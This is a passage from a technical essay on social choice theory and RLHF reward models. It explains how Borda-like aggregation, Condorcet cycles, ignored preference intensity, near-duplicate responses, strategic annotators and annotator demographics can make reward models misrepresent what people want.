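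The theorem also covers only the order of the scores, but the policy depends on the gaps between them too. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) points out that two reward functions with the same ranking lead to the same policy if there is no penalty for drifting from the starting model, but not necessarily if there is one.

### Five annotators and three responses

Suppose five annotators rank three responses from best to worst. Three rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Three of the five prefer A to B, and the same three prefer A to C. This makes A the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each other response. All five prefer B to C.

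A wins 60% of comparisons with each rival, so its Borda score is 0.6. B wins 40% of comparisons with A and all of those with C, so its score is 0.7. C wins 40% of comparisons with A and none with B, so its score is 0.2. If we set C's reward to 0, the fitted rewards are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B, so B comes first.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first response | Prediction of the fitted model |
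|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model's predictions are wrong for all three pairs, and it predicts that most people prefer B to A when most prefer A. But its average for each response is correct. For B, the predictions of 58% against A and 82% against C average to the correct 70%. Training a policy on this model then magnifies B's small lead over A. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of writing B rather than A by about 20.

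B is not obviously the wrong answer, because two of the five annotators rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours broad acceptability, so it tends to pick a compromise that no group strongly objects to. The classic criticism is that this also favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

A stronger objection is that B leads A only because everyone prefers B to C. That same preference means there is no reason to write C at all. If developers sample C less often, B's win over it counts for less. B leads only if C makes up more than a fifth of the responses sampled for comparison, and below that share A leads. Adding near-copies of C would have the same effect as sampling C more often. The ranking can therefore change without any change in the annotators' opinions, and unlimited data would not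 prevent this.

Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They estimated how much each political group valued each answer option, then calculated whether the Borda ranking would change if some options appeared in more comparisons than others. The ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), including 136 where the top option could change. In half the cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. However, answering survey questions is quite different from comparing responses to a prompt. For example, one question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers had to infer a utility from people's predictions about their own behaviour.

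### Taking a majority vote on each pair first

Developers sometimes collect several labels for a pair and keep only the majority's choice, assuming that the minority labels are noise. This changes the aggregation rule. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent deployments have done this.

In the cleaned data from the five annotators, A always beats B and C, and B always beats C, so the fitted ranking is now A, B, C. The Borda theorem still applies, but to the cleaned votes, where each response's score depends only on how many rivals it beats. This is the Copeland rule, which Arthur Copeland described in 1951. It ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one, and it gives a 51–49 win the same weight as a unanimous one.

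Cleaning the data also removes any record of disagreement. If A beats B in every remaining comparison, a larger gap between their scores always fits the data better, so the scores keep moving apart until something else stops them, such as a penalty on large scores or the end of training. The larger gap gives a policy trained on those scores even less incentive to produce B, the response that two-fifths of the annotators preferred.

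When developers collect only one label per pair, every result in the data is already 1–0 without any cleaning. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF then respects pairwise majorities and ranks a Condorcet winner first. This guarantee is limited because a lone annotator may belong to the minority. If one of the two people who prefer B judges A against B, the data record a win for B even though most people prefer A.

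Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a model to predict the table of win rates and choose the rule afterwards, since both Borda and Copeland need only that table. Some familiar rules, such as counting first places, need more. Suppose one annotator ranks the responses B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B. All three pairs split evenly. They also split evenly if the rankings are A, B, C and C, B, A. But one annotator ranks A first in the second case and nobody does in the first, so first places cannot be counted from pairwise results alone.

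### Preference intensity and the Pell Grant

Borda and Copeland both count choices, and neither accounts for preference intensity, which is how much better someone finds one response than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm this can do with an imagined chatbot that helps American students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would rather read something else, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. The majority benefits slightly, while poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

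We can add some illustrative utilities:

| Students | Share | Utility without the information | Utility with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | 10 | 9 |
| Low-income | 20% | 0 | 10 |
| Average | | 8 | 9.2 |

Average utility, or welfare, is higher with the information. But if students always choose the answer they prefer, 80% choose the one without it, and the reward model scores that answer 1.39 higher. The gap is the same as for two goldfish poems on which annotators split 80–20, although the minority has much more at stake here.

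A reward model may fail to maximise welfare even when the majority in every pairwise comparison prefers the option with the higher average utility, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show with an example. Option A gives 60% of people a utility of 10 and the rest 0. Option B gives 90% of people 3 and the rest 1, and option C gives everyone 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. A beats both B and C 60–40, and B beats C 90–10. But B's Borda score, its average share of the vote against the other two options, is 0.65, while A's is 0.6. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although its average utility is less than half of A's.

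Shirali and colleagues call a similar effect "mediocrity promotion". In their example, a third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have a higher average utility than medium ones, but medium ones have the highest Borda score. The size of the effect depends heavily on how people choose. If users always pick the summary they prefer, medium summaries win two-thirds of their comparisons. If users' choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, as the paper assumes, medium summaries win only 50.3%.

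### Why comparisons do not reveal welfare

A better loss function could not fix the Pell Grant result, for the same reason that no algorithm can always recover average utilities when objectives conflict. Suppose the information were worth only 3 to low-income students instead of 10. Every student would still choose as before, but average utility with the information would fall to 7.8, below the 8 without it, so leaving it out would now be the better choice.

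Real choices may carry more information, because people waver when they care little and choose consistently when they care a lot. If the students' choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, high-income students choose the answer without the information 73% of the time, and low-income students almost never do. That answer then wins 58% of all comparisons instead of 80%, so the choices partly reflect how much students care, but not enough to change the ranking. The effect is limited because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out. Raising a student's gain from 5 to 10 increases the chance that they choose the information only from 99.3% to 99.995%.

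A cleverer analysis of the 58% would not help, because the same figure would result if every student mildly preferred to leave the information out, by 0.34 units of utility. In that case, leaving it out would be right. Halpern and colleagues explain that this ambiguity arises for any formula linking utility to choice unless the formula is a straight line, in which case doubling someone's gain would double its effect on the vote.

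Gölz and colleagues point out that if we could watch one person make each comparison many times, we could estimate how far apart the two options' utilities are for that person from how often their choice varied. But pooled datasets don't record which choices came from the same person, and each person may have compared a given pair only once.

Pooled comparisons rank responses by average utility if, as in the earlier defence of approximation, the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every response. The higher a response's average, the more likely it then is to beat any given rival, and so the higher its Borda score. Different tastes in prose style might come close to meeting this condition, but the Pell Grant example doesn't, because the noise has a different distribution for each response. Students' utilities are 2 above the average or 8 below it without the information,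 and 0.2 below or 0.8 above with it.

Pooled comparisons are also a good guide when people's utility gaps are similar. Shirali and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the pooled win rate equals the win rate of a single person with the average utilities, plus an error proportional to the variance of the utility gap across people. They also prove that the usual kinds of estimator cannot recover this variance from anonymous comparisons, so a developer can't use the same data to check whether the error is small.

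### How much welfare is lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss in average utility by a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose A over B with probability σ(s × (A's utility − B's utility)), where σ is the logistic function and s measures how sharply choices respond to utility. When s is 5, a person who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the better one 99.3% of the time.

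If each person makes one comparison, there is a proof that no method can guarantee a distortion below about s/2. At s = 5, every method therefore gives some population at most about 40% of the achievable average. Borda's worst-case distortion is higher. It is at least about s when s is large, and it grows no faster than s². These figures leave out the drift penalty. If the policy must stay close to its starting model, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows exponentially with s, and it has no limit when developers choose the two responses in each pair in a correlated way.

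We can infer little about an ordinary dataset from a worst case. Shirali and colleagues relabelled the HH-RLHF dataset as if its labels came from three equal-sized groups who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively, then trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on the pooled labels. The model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the groups' average utility. This is fairly good, but the groups disagreed only about length, and the researchers had invented the groups' utilities. The equivalent figure for real annotators is unknown because nobody has measured their utilities.

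An average can also hide who bears the loss, so *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) breaks the shortfall down by participant and group. In the Pell Grant example, leaving out the information reduces average utility by 1.2, or 13%, but low-income students lose 10 each while everyone else gains 1.

### Comparing utilities between people

All these calculations assume that a unit of utility means the same for everyone. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not justify this assumption, because it leaves the scale of each person's utilities arbitrary. We could divide the low-income students' utilities by ten, giving 0 without the information and 1 with it, and they would still make the same choices, including choices between gambles. But average utility would be 8 without the information and 7.4 with it, so leaving it out would maximise welfare.

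Maximising welfare therefore requires a way to compare one person's gains with another's, and this has to come from something other than their choices. That holds even if one accepts the economist John Harsanyi's defence of welfare as a goal. One option is to put everyone on the same scale, scoring the response each person likes best as 1 and the one they like least as 0. With only two responses, each response's total welfare is then the number of people who prefer it, so the one the high-income students prefer wins 80–20.

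Another option is to infer intensity from consistency, as Gölz and colleagues in effect do by using the same s for everyone. This implies that two people who waver equally often have the same amount at stake, but people also waver because they are tired, in a hurry or new to the subject. A low-income student who has never heard of the Pell Grant might choose almost at random and so seem not to care about it.

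I think most readers would still find the example convincing, because we know something about the students' lives that the comparisons do not contain. From this knowledge, we can reasonably judge that being able to afford college matters more to one student than skipping an irrelevant paragraph does to another.

### In defence of ignoring intensity

Counting choices also has the advantage of limiting how much one person's strong feelings can affect the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people always choose what they prefer, a response's Borda score equals its average percentile, which is the fraction of all responses it beats in each person's ranking by utility, averaged over everyone. Someone who feels strongly about a response can therefore do no more for it than rank it first.

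A reward model trained on choices underweights how strongly people feel, which limits the power of people with extreme preferences. Suppose 1% of users would gain 1,000 units of utility from an assistant that mocks a religious minority, and everyone else would lose 5. Mockery would raise average utility by about 5, so a welfare-maximising policy would provide it. The reward model would score mockery far below the alternative, because 99% of users prefer the alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, but conclude that underweighting intensity may be good or bad depending on the setting.

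If developers weighted annotators' answers by how much they said they cared, anyone could gain influence by exaggerating. Annotators can also answer strategically when choosing between two responses, but each answer can change the count by only one vote.

The same limit on influence applies to the users who enjoy mockery and to the low-income students, and the comparisons provide no basis for treating the two groups differently. A developer who wanted the chatbot to mention the Pell Grant could give low-income students' choices extra weight, but would have to record which choices came from those students and decide to count each one more than four times as much as anybody else's.

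## Fairness conditions that a single score breaks

After giving low-income students' choices extra weight, the developer still needs a rule for combining everyone's choices. Social choice theorists usually judge such rules by listing conditions a fair rule should meet and checking which ones each rule breaks. Standard reward model training breaks several of these conditions, and some of the failures matter much more than others.

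### Arrow's theorem

The best-known result of this kind is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that take a complete ranking from each person and return one collective ranking. Arrow set four conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any rankings people might submit.
- Unanimity: if everyone ranks A above B, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence: the collective order of A and B depends only on how each person orders those two, wherever they place C.
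- No dictator: no single person's preferences always prevail, whatever everybody else thinks.

With at least two people and three options, no rule meets all four.

Borda violates independence. Of the five annotators in the previous section, three rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B comes first with a Borda score of 0.7, and A has 0.6. Suppose the two annotators change their minds only about C, and rank the responses B, A, C. A's score rises to 0.8 and B's stays at 0.7. A now comes first, although all five annotators still order A and B as they did before.

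Someone who places C between B and A probably prefers B to A more strongly than someone who ranks B and A next to each other, so C's position is weak evidence of how strong that preference is. The economist Eric Maskin argued in 2025 that Arrow's independence condition is too strict, partly because it makes a rule ignore this evidence.

Abhilash Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and draws lessons for building AI systems democratically. The theorem applies in an idealised case where every annotator has a complete ranking, developers sample all pairs evenly, and each response's score can be set independently of the others. Training then combines the annotators' rankings into a single ranking, so it must break one of Arrow's fairness conditions.

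But developers fit reward models to proportions. If these follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, A scores higher than B whenever most people prefer A to B, C makes no difference, and all the other conditions hold too. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem, which shows only that a rule must fail for some set of rankings, not how often people have such rankings. In practice, it matters how far real proportions depart from the formula.

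Proportions can also carry some information about preference intensity, which Arrow's framework excludes. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* argues more generally that well-known results about voting don't immediately apply to RLHF because the two settings differ. Halpern and colleagues describe two of these differences. First, a reward model has to generalise to responses, prompts and users that are missing from its data, whereas an election has a fixed list of candidates. Second, people experience the policy rather than the reward model, so a fair ranking of responses doesn't guarantee a fair policy.

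### Majorities that go round in a circle

A group can have circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses in the order A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, and it leaves no Condorcet winner.

Jing Dong, Yaoliang Yu and Pascal Poupart use these proportions in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. To predict a two-to-one majority, the Bradley–Terry model needs a score gap equal to the logarithm of the odds, log 2, or about 0.69. Going once round the cycle, the three gaps would have to add up to 3 log 2, about 2.08. But for any three scores

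(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

so no scores can fit. The best a reward model can do is to give all three responses the same score and predict 50% for every pair. Its average loss is then 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that could predict each pair separately.

Any ranking of the three responses would contradict at least one majority, so the problem lies in requiring a ranking rather than in the reward model. Equal scores also have a sensible effect on the policy, which keeps its initial mixture of the three responses. To keep the circular pattern, developers have to work with the pairwise preferences directly, as Nash learning does.

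Dong and colleagues' main contribution concerns how cycles interact with the way a reward model represents text. A reward model calculates each score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the response, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong and colleagues split the reward model's extra loss, compared with perfect knowledge of the win rates, into two parts:

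extra loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. It is the information lost by replacing each pair's true win rate with the average over all pairs the model cannot distinguish, measured with the same KL divergence as the drift penalty. The agreement cost is the KL divergence between those averaged win rates and the predictions of the fitted scores. It is positive whenever no set of scores can reproduce the averages.

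Suppose the embedding in the example can't distinguish A from C. A beats B two to one and C loses to B two to one, so on average the merged response ties with B. This removes the cycle, and equal scores fit the averages perfectly, so all the extra loss is embedding loss. If a richer embedding separates A from C, the embedding loss falls to zero, but the cycle returns and agreement loss replaces it. The total extra loss is about 0.057 in both cases.

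Dong and colleagues tested this on simulated annotators and three real datasets: ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi types, and people's choices between chatbot replies in the MT-Bench benchmark. As they added dimensions to the embedding, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

That conclusion needs qualifying, because a model with the richer embedding could reproduce the coarser model's scores without using the extra detail. The lowest achievable total therefore cannot rise as the embedding gets finer. If the measured total does rise, the cause must be something else, such as imperfect fitting or a limit on how far apart the scores can be. A positive agreement cost also doesn't prove that there are cycles. The five annotators with a Condorcet winner have no cycle, yet the fitted scores mispredict all three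 pairs.

Cycles become much more likely as the number of responses grows. Dong and colleagues cite a proof by Liu and colleagues that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows, but adding annotators is not enough on its own. With three responses, if every ranking is equally likely, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9% as more people vote. Sixty responses can be divided into 20 separate groups of three, and the chance that at least one of these groups forms a cycle is about 84%. Real annotators share many opinions, so cycles are rarer in practice than these figures suggest.

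### Near-copies of a response

Suppose the five annotators first see only A and B. Three prefer A, so A wins. Then the developer adds C, a paraphrase of B with one clumsy sentence. The annotators now rank all three as in the original example, so B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

Language models tend to produce near-copies, giving the same few answers in many slightly different wordings. Developers can merge exact duplicates before training, but paraphrases are harder to find. The number of paraphrases depends on how developers sampled and filtered the responses, and should not affect which answer is best. Near-copies act like extra sampling, which could change the ranking for a fifth of the Pew survey questions.

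Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proved in 2025 that standard training is not robust to near-copies of responses, and proposed a remedy that Halpern and colleagues describe. The method weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other response in the set. It then multiplies each comparison's term in the loss by the weights of both responses, and adds a small penalty on large scores. If a dataset contained ten versions of one answer that annotators found equally good, the ten together would have roughly the weight of a single response.

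The guarantee assumes that preferences change gradually as the text changes, so annotators should split almost evenly between near-identical responses. The five-annotator example violates this assumption because everyone prefers B to its clumsy paraphrase, C. If A gets a weight of one half, B and C get a quarter each, and a response counts as tying with itself, B still wins with a weighted Borda score of 0.575 to A's 0.55. Without the weights, B overtakes A once more than 80% of annotators prefer B to C. The weights raise that threshold to 90%, so they help only in a narrow range.

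The remedy also depends on how the developer measures similarity. "Take 20 mg" and "take 200 mg" are almost the same text, but one could kill the reader. A measure based on wording would treat them as near-copies, while one based on medical meaning would not. Halpern and colleagues point out that the developer must now decide when two responses count as close, instead of detecting duplicates. That decision affects the ranking, so it is partly a judgement about which differences matter.

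### Overruling everyone

If every annotator prefers response A to response B, the Borda ranking places A above B. Each annotator also prefers A to everything they rank below B, so A wins more comparisons than B. But this argument can fail when the scores share parameters, as they do in a real reward model.

A small invented example shows what can go wrong. A reward model scores replies by a weighted sum of their length and their accuracy, and training can change only the two weights. The data contain four replies to one prompt:

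| Reply | Length in words | Accuracy out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 5.0 |
| Medium | 200 | 2.0 |
| Long | 1,100 | 5.0 |
| Corrected long | 1,100 | 5.2 |

All the annotators like accuracy, but they care more about length. Sixty per cent like long replies and rank the four, from best to worst, as corrected long, long, medium, short. The other 40% like short replies and rank them short, medium, corrected long, long. Everyone prefers the corrected long reply to the uncorrected one.

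If annotators compare every pair equally often, the weights that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss are about +0.048 for each hundred words and −0.030 for each point of accuracy. The reward model therefore scores the corrected reply lower than the uncorrected one, although every annotator prefers the corrected one. The gap is only 0.006, but the negative weight on accuracy would penalise accuracy in every other reply the model scores.

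The negative weight on accuracy compensates for a poor fit on length. Annotators split 60–40 both over an extra 100 words (medium against short) and over an extra 1,000 (long against short). A reward that rises steadily with length can't predict the same split for both. Penalising accuracy brings the predictions closer to the data because it increases the inaccurate medium reply's lead over the short one and reduces the long reply's lead over the medium one. The comparison on which everyone agrees has little influence because the two replies differ by only 0.2 points.

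Luise Ge and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this can happen with a broad family of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss, whenever the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. It can happen even if, as in the example, each annotator's own ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features. In that case, some set of weights matches the unanimous preference, but training doesn't find it. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out an incorrect value in the original proof and say it is easy to correct.

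Modern reward models are far more flexible than a weighted sum, and developers usually train the embedding too, but flexibility alone doesn't restore the guarantee. In 2026, Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to rewards that are polynomials of limited degree. They also found that unanimity holds if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly, although the reward can still contradict majorities. According to Dong and colleagues, the same paper shows that a suitable reweighting of the loss can enforce both conditions.

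Ge and colleagues fix this by building the ranking one place at a time. Their method goes through the responses in Copeland order and accepts a response for the next place only if some weighted sum could rank it there without overruling a unanimous preference. This works if every annotator's ranking comes from a weighted sum, but a developer cannot check this condition without collecting complete rankings.

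Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption. They score each response as the weighted sum plus its own adjustment, then look for the smallest total adjustment that makes the scores agree with every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as the cycles allow. A solution always exists. However, a new response has no adjustment, so only the weighted sum is useful after training. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the weighted sum for each comparison it gets wrong.

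### Lost welfare

A rule can respect every unanimous preference and still give people much less than they could have had. The previous section gave approximate bounds on distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to what a method delivers. With s again measuring how sharply choices respond to utility, the exact lower limit that Gölz and colleagues prove for any method, when each person makes one comparison, is

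(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

At s = 5 this is 2.53. Borda's distortion is at most the square of the same expression, which is 6.4 at s = 5, so the Borda winner has at least about 16% of the best average utility.

The limit arises because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens, which gives small gaps in utility a disproportionate effect on the vote. Take s = 5, and suppose just under 20% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses A, while the majority chooses against it only 62% of the time. These effects cancel, and every pair of responses splits 50–50. A's average utility is 0.20 and every other response's is 0.08, but no analysis of the comparisons could identify A as the response with the highest average utility.

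Asking each person more than one question could help, because the minority's answers would follow a pattern. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per annotator can, under some structural assumptions, reveal the mix of preferences in a population. A developer could then maximise average utility, or a measure that gives more weight to the worst off. But the data would have to record which answers came from the same person, and the training method would have to use that record. Borda and ordinary RLHF don't use it, so the same lower limit applies to them however many comparisons each person makes.

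RLHF can do much worse when a drift penalty keeps the policy close to its starting model. The following numbers fit a construction by Gölz and colleagues, again with s = 5:

| Group | Share | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Suppose 99% of the responses sampled for comparison are C. The scores of A and B then depend almost entirely on how often they beat C. B wins 3.6% of the time, because a few people like it very much, and A wins 3.2%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although people prefer A in 71% of direct comparisons between the two. If the starting model almost never writes C and the penalty prevents the policy from learning to, training shifts the policy from A towards B, whose average utility is less than a sixth of A's. The ordering of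 A and B would be harmless if the policy could write C, which has the highest score.

The construction depends on annotators judging responses that the starting model rarely produces. It seems more natural for developers to sample the compared responses from the starting model itself. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case, where the largest loss they have proved is the ordinary one, roughly proportional to s.

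The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users choose between the answers of two anonymous language models. The leaderboard fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes of people with very different tasks, so the top-ranked language model could be much less useful on average than one below it. The ranking also depends on which models users compare, and Gölz and colleagues are concerned that the leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often.

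### Answering strategically

Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the original five-annotator example, three people want A but B ranks first. If one of the three pretends to prefer C to B, B's Borda score falls from 0.7 to 0.6, matching A's, so the reward model scores A and B equally. If the policy starts out equally likely to write either and β is 0.1, this one false answer raises A's share from about 5% to about 50%. If a second of the three gives the same false answer, A ranks first.

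One measure of the incentive to answer falsely is regret, the most someone could get by answering in any other way minus what they get by answering truthfully. An and Du describe regret as a tool for designing auctions. If A is worth 1 to the annotator, B 0.5 and C 0, the false answer raises their expected utility from about 0.52 to 0.75, a regret of about 0.23.

Changing the voting rule wouldn't remove the problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s shows that if a rule always picks a single winner and at least three options can win, either one person dictates the result or somebody can sometimes gain by lying. Choosing at random can avoid this, but has drawbacks. For example, a rule that picks one annotator at random and follows their first choice gives nobody a reason to lie, but it could pick a response that everyone else hates.

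In practice, the annotator in the example needs to know how the other four will answer and to be shown B and C together. Neither is likely in a dataset with many thousands of comparisons by people who never meet. Paid annotators may also have little reason to care which response wins, and they could lose work if their answers look careless. The risk is greater when a company trains on feedback from its own users, who care how the assistant behaves and can organise. An and Du list robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

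### Respecting majorities, and the evidence from real data

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well if it violates almost all the basic conditions of social choice theory, including those that protect majorities. They answer that it satisfies some of these conditions under certain assumptions. According to Dong and colleagues, the result assumes that a single annotator labels each pair, as in the previous section. Nasipuri and colleagues describe a version of RLHF that also respects majorities by weighting the loss according to which response the majority preferred.

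The single-label defence is weakened by the chance that a lone annotator belongs to the minority. It also relies on a proof that lets each response's score vary independently. A real reward model gives similar scores to similar responses, so a hundred near-identical pairs with one label each, split 60–40 overall, affect it much as a single pair with that split would. The model can then behave like Borda again, even though no pair has more than one label.

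Following the majority is not always an improvement either. In the Pell Grant example, a reward model that follows the majority still favors a response that leaves out the information low-income students need.

Some of the most direct evidence on how often these failures occur comes from Nasipuri and colleagues. They used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. The data contain 2,710 cases in which five people ranked four statements written by a language model. In each trial they took 500 cases, converted the 2,000 statements into embeddings with an existing language model, and fitted a weighted sum:

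| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry training | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| Smallest adjustments | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Adjustments with a penalty for errors | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Standard training rarely overruled all five people, but it overruled a majority of them in more than a fifth of the remaining comparisons. Borda never overrules everyone, so the unanimous reversals must come from the shared weights or from imperfect training. The majority reversals could come from those causes or from Borda. Many of them may matter little, because a majority of five people can be as narrow as three to two.

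The new methods did much better, but Nasipuri and colleagues counted errors on the same comparisons they had used for fitting, so the table doesn't show how well any method would rank new statements. A weighted sum of fixed embeddings is also a much cruder model than the reward models companies train by adjusting the whole network. Companies could run the same count on their own reward models if they had several people judge each pair and kept every label, including the ones a majority vote would discard.

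## Whose preferences reward models reflect in practice

An aggregation rule can combine only the preferences in the data, which depend on who the annotators are, what instructions they follow, and how often each group's judgements appear. Leanings the pretrained model had before any labelling also affect the reward model's scores. Most studies test finished reward models, whose leanings could come from any of these sources.

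### Annotators and their instructions

A few dozen people can supply an entire dataset. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, count 53 workers behind 92,900 training comparisons of Reddit summaries, or about 1,750 comparisons each. HH-RLHF came from 115 annotators, according to Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They compare it with PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, and with Community Alignment, a dataset they collected themselves at Meta:

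| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Average comparisons per annotator | 1,473 | 18 | 65 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Separates annotators' choices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

PRISM includes samples from the United States and Britain balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, and Community Alignment includes similar samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. HH-RLHF has no balanced sample and doesn't show which choices came from the same annotator, so outsiders can't use it to check whether one group's preferences dominate.

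Agreement rates don't show whether a stable minority of people has different tastes. Wang and colleagues, who built the diffusion reward model, cite about 63% agreement between annotators on HH-RLHF. Anthropic gave that figure for agreement between its researchers and the annotators. Agreement would be about 63% if every pair of responses split people about 75 to 25, which could reflect a stable minority. It would also be about 63% if everyone agreed on a quarter of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, in which case there would be no such minority.

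The effect of instructions is easier to see. In the jailbreak test described earlier, the reward model trained on helpfulness labels favoured harmful replies far more often than the one trained on harmlessness labels. Both sets of labels came from a similar mix of annotators and GPT-3.5, so most of the difference must come from the labelling criterion. An annotator's background may matter much more when the instructions leave the answer open than when they determine it.

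Some reward models show a dialect bias that could come from annotators. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They translated 1,843 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. After translation, the models picked the chosen response 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. One model favoured refusing to reveal a partner's iPhone PIN when the text was in mainstream English, but favoured revealing it after translation.

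All 17 reward models also gave higher scores to the mainstream versions of the responses. This second result is less secure because it didn't hold on 2,365 pairs written by people, where six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American version higher, and two showed no clear difference. Some of the penalty on translated text may therefore reflect awkward translation, since speakers rated the naturalness of one set of translation rules at only 3 out of 5. As Mire and colleagues point out, little is known about who labels most reward datasets, so it is hard to say whether the drop in accuracy comes from annotators' attitudes or from a shortage of such text in pretraining.

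### How often each group's judgements appear

The standard loss weights every comparison equally, so an annotator who makes 1,000 comparisons has a hundred times the weight of one who makes ten, and a group's influence depends on its share of the labels. The jailbreak test showed this effect for criteria, since the reward model trained on both kinds of label fell between the models trained on only one kind. The evidence about people is less direct. A direct test would vary each group's share of the labels while keeping the prompts and the pretrained model fixed.

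A group's preferences can also be missing from the data even when its members provide many labels, because annotators choose only among the responses they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the language model that writes the candidate responses never produces the religious reply, annotators who would prefer it cannot choose it.

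To find out how common this is, they used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. They had 21 language models answer 60 everyday prompts, and GPT-4o classified the answers. Only 15% of sets of four independently written responses included at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included at least one that expressed survival values. They also surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, and the models' English responses covered the preferences of only 41% of them.

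Asking one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values" raised coverage of traditional values to 60% and of survival values to 53%.

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether enough labels could make up for a narrow choice of responses. They took the prompts from PRISM and had the GPT-4o judge always choose the response closer to one particular value, as if every annotator held it. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 language models, expressed that value better than the untuned model only about half the time, no better than chance. Models fine-tuned on deliberately varied responses from a single language model did so about 70 to 90% of the time.

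These were policies, not reward models, and the same judge both labelled the data and marked the results. But one of the training methods was direct preference optimization, which uses the same kind of pairwise loss as a reward model, so the problem probably affects reward models too. If so, recruiting more religious annotators would help little unless the responses they compare differ in how religious they are.

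### What the pretrained model contributes

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of test that Lambert, Gilbert and Zick had proposed, which changes the pretrained model but keeps the comparisons the same.

One method has a reward model score every token in its vocabulary (every word or word fragment) as the answer to a question. Two reward models trained by the same developer on the same preference data scored different answers highest for "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

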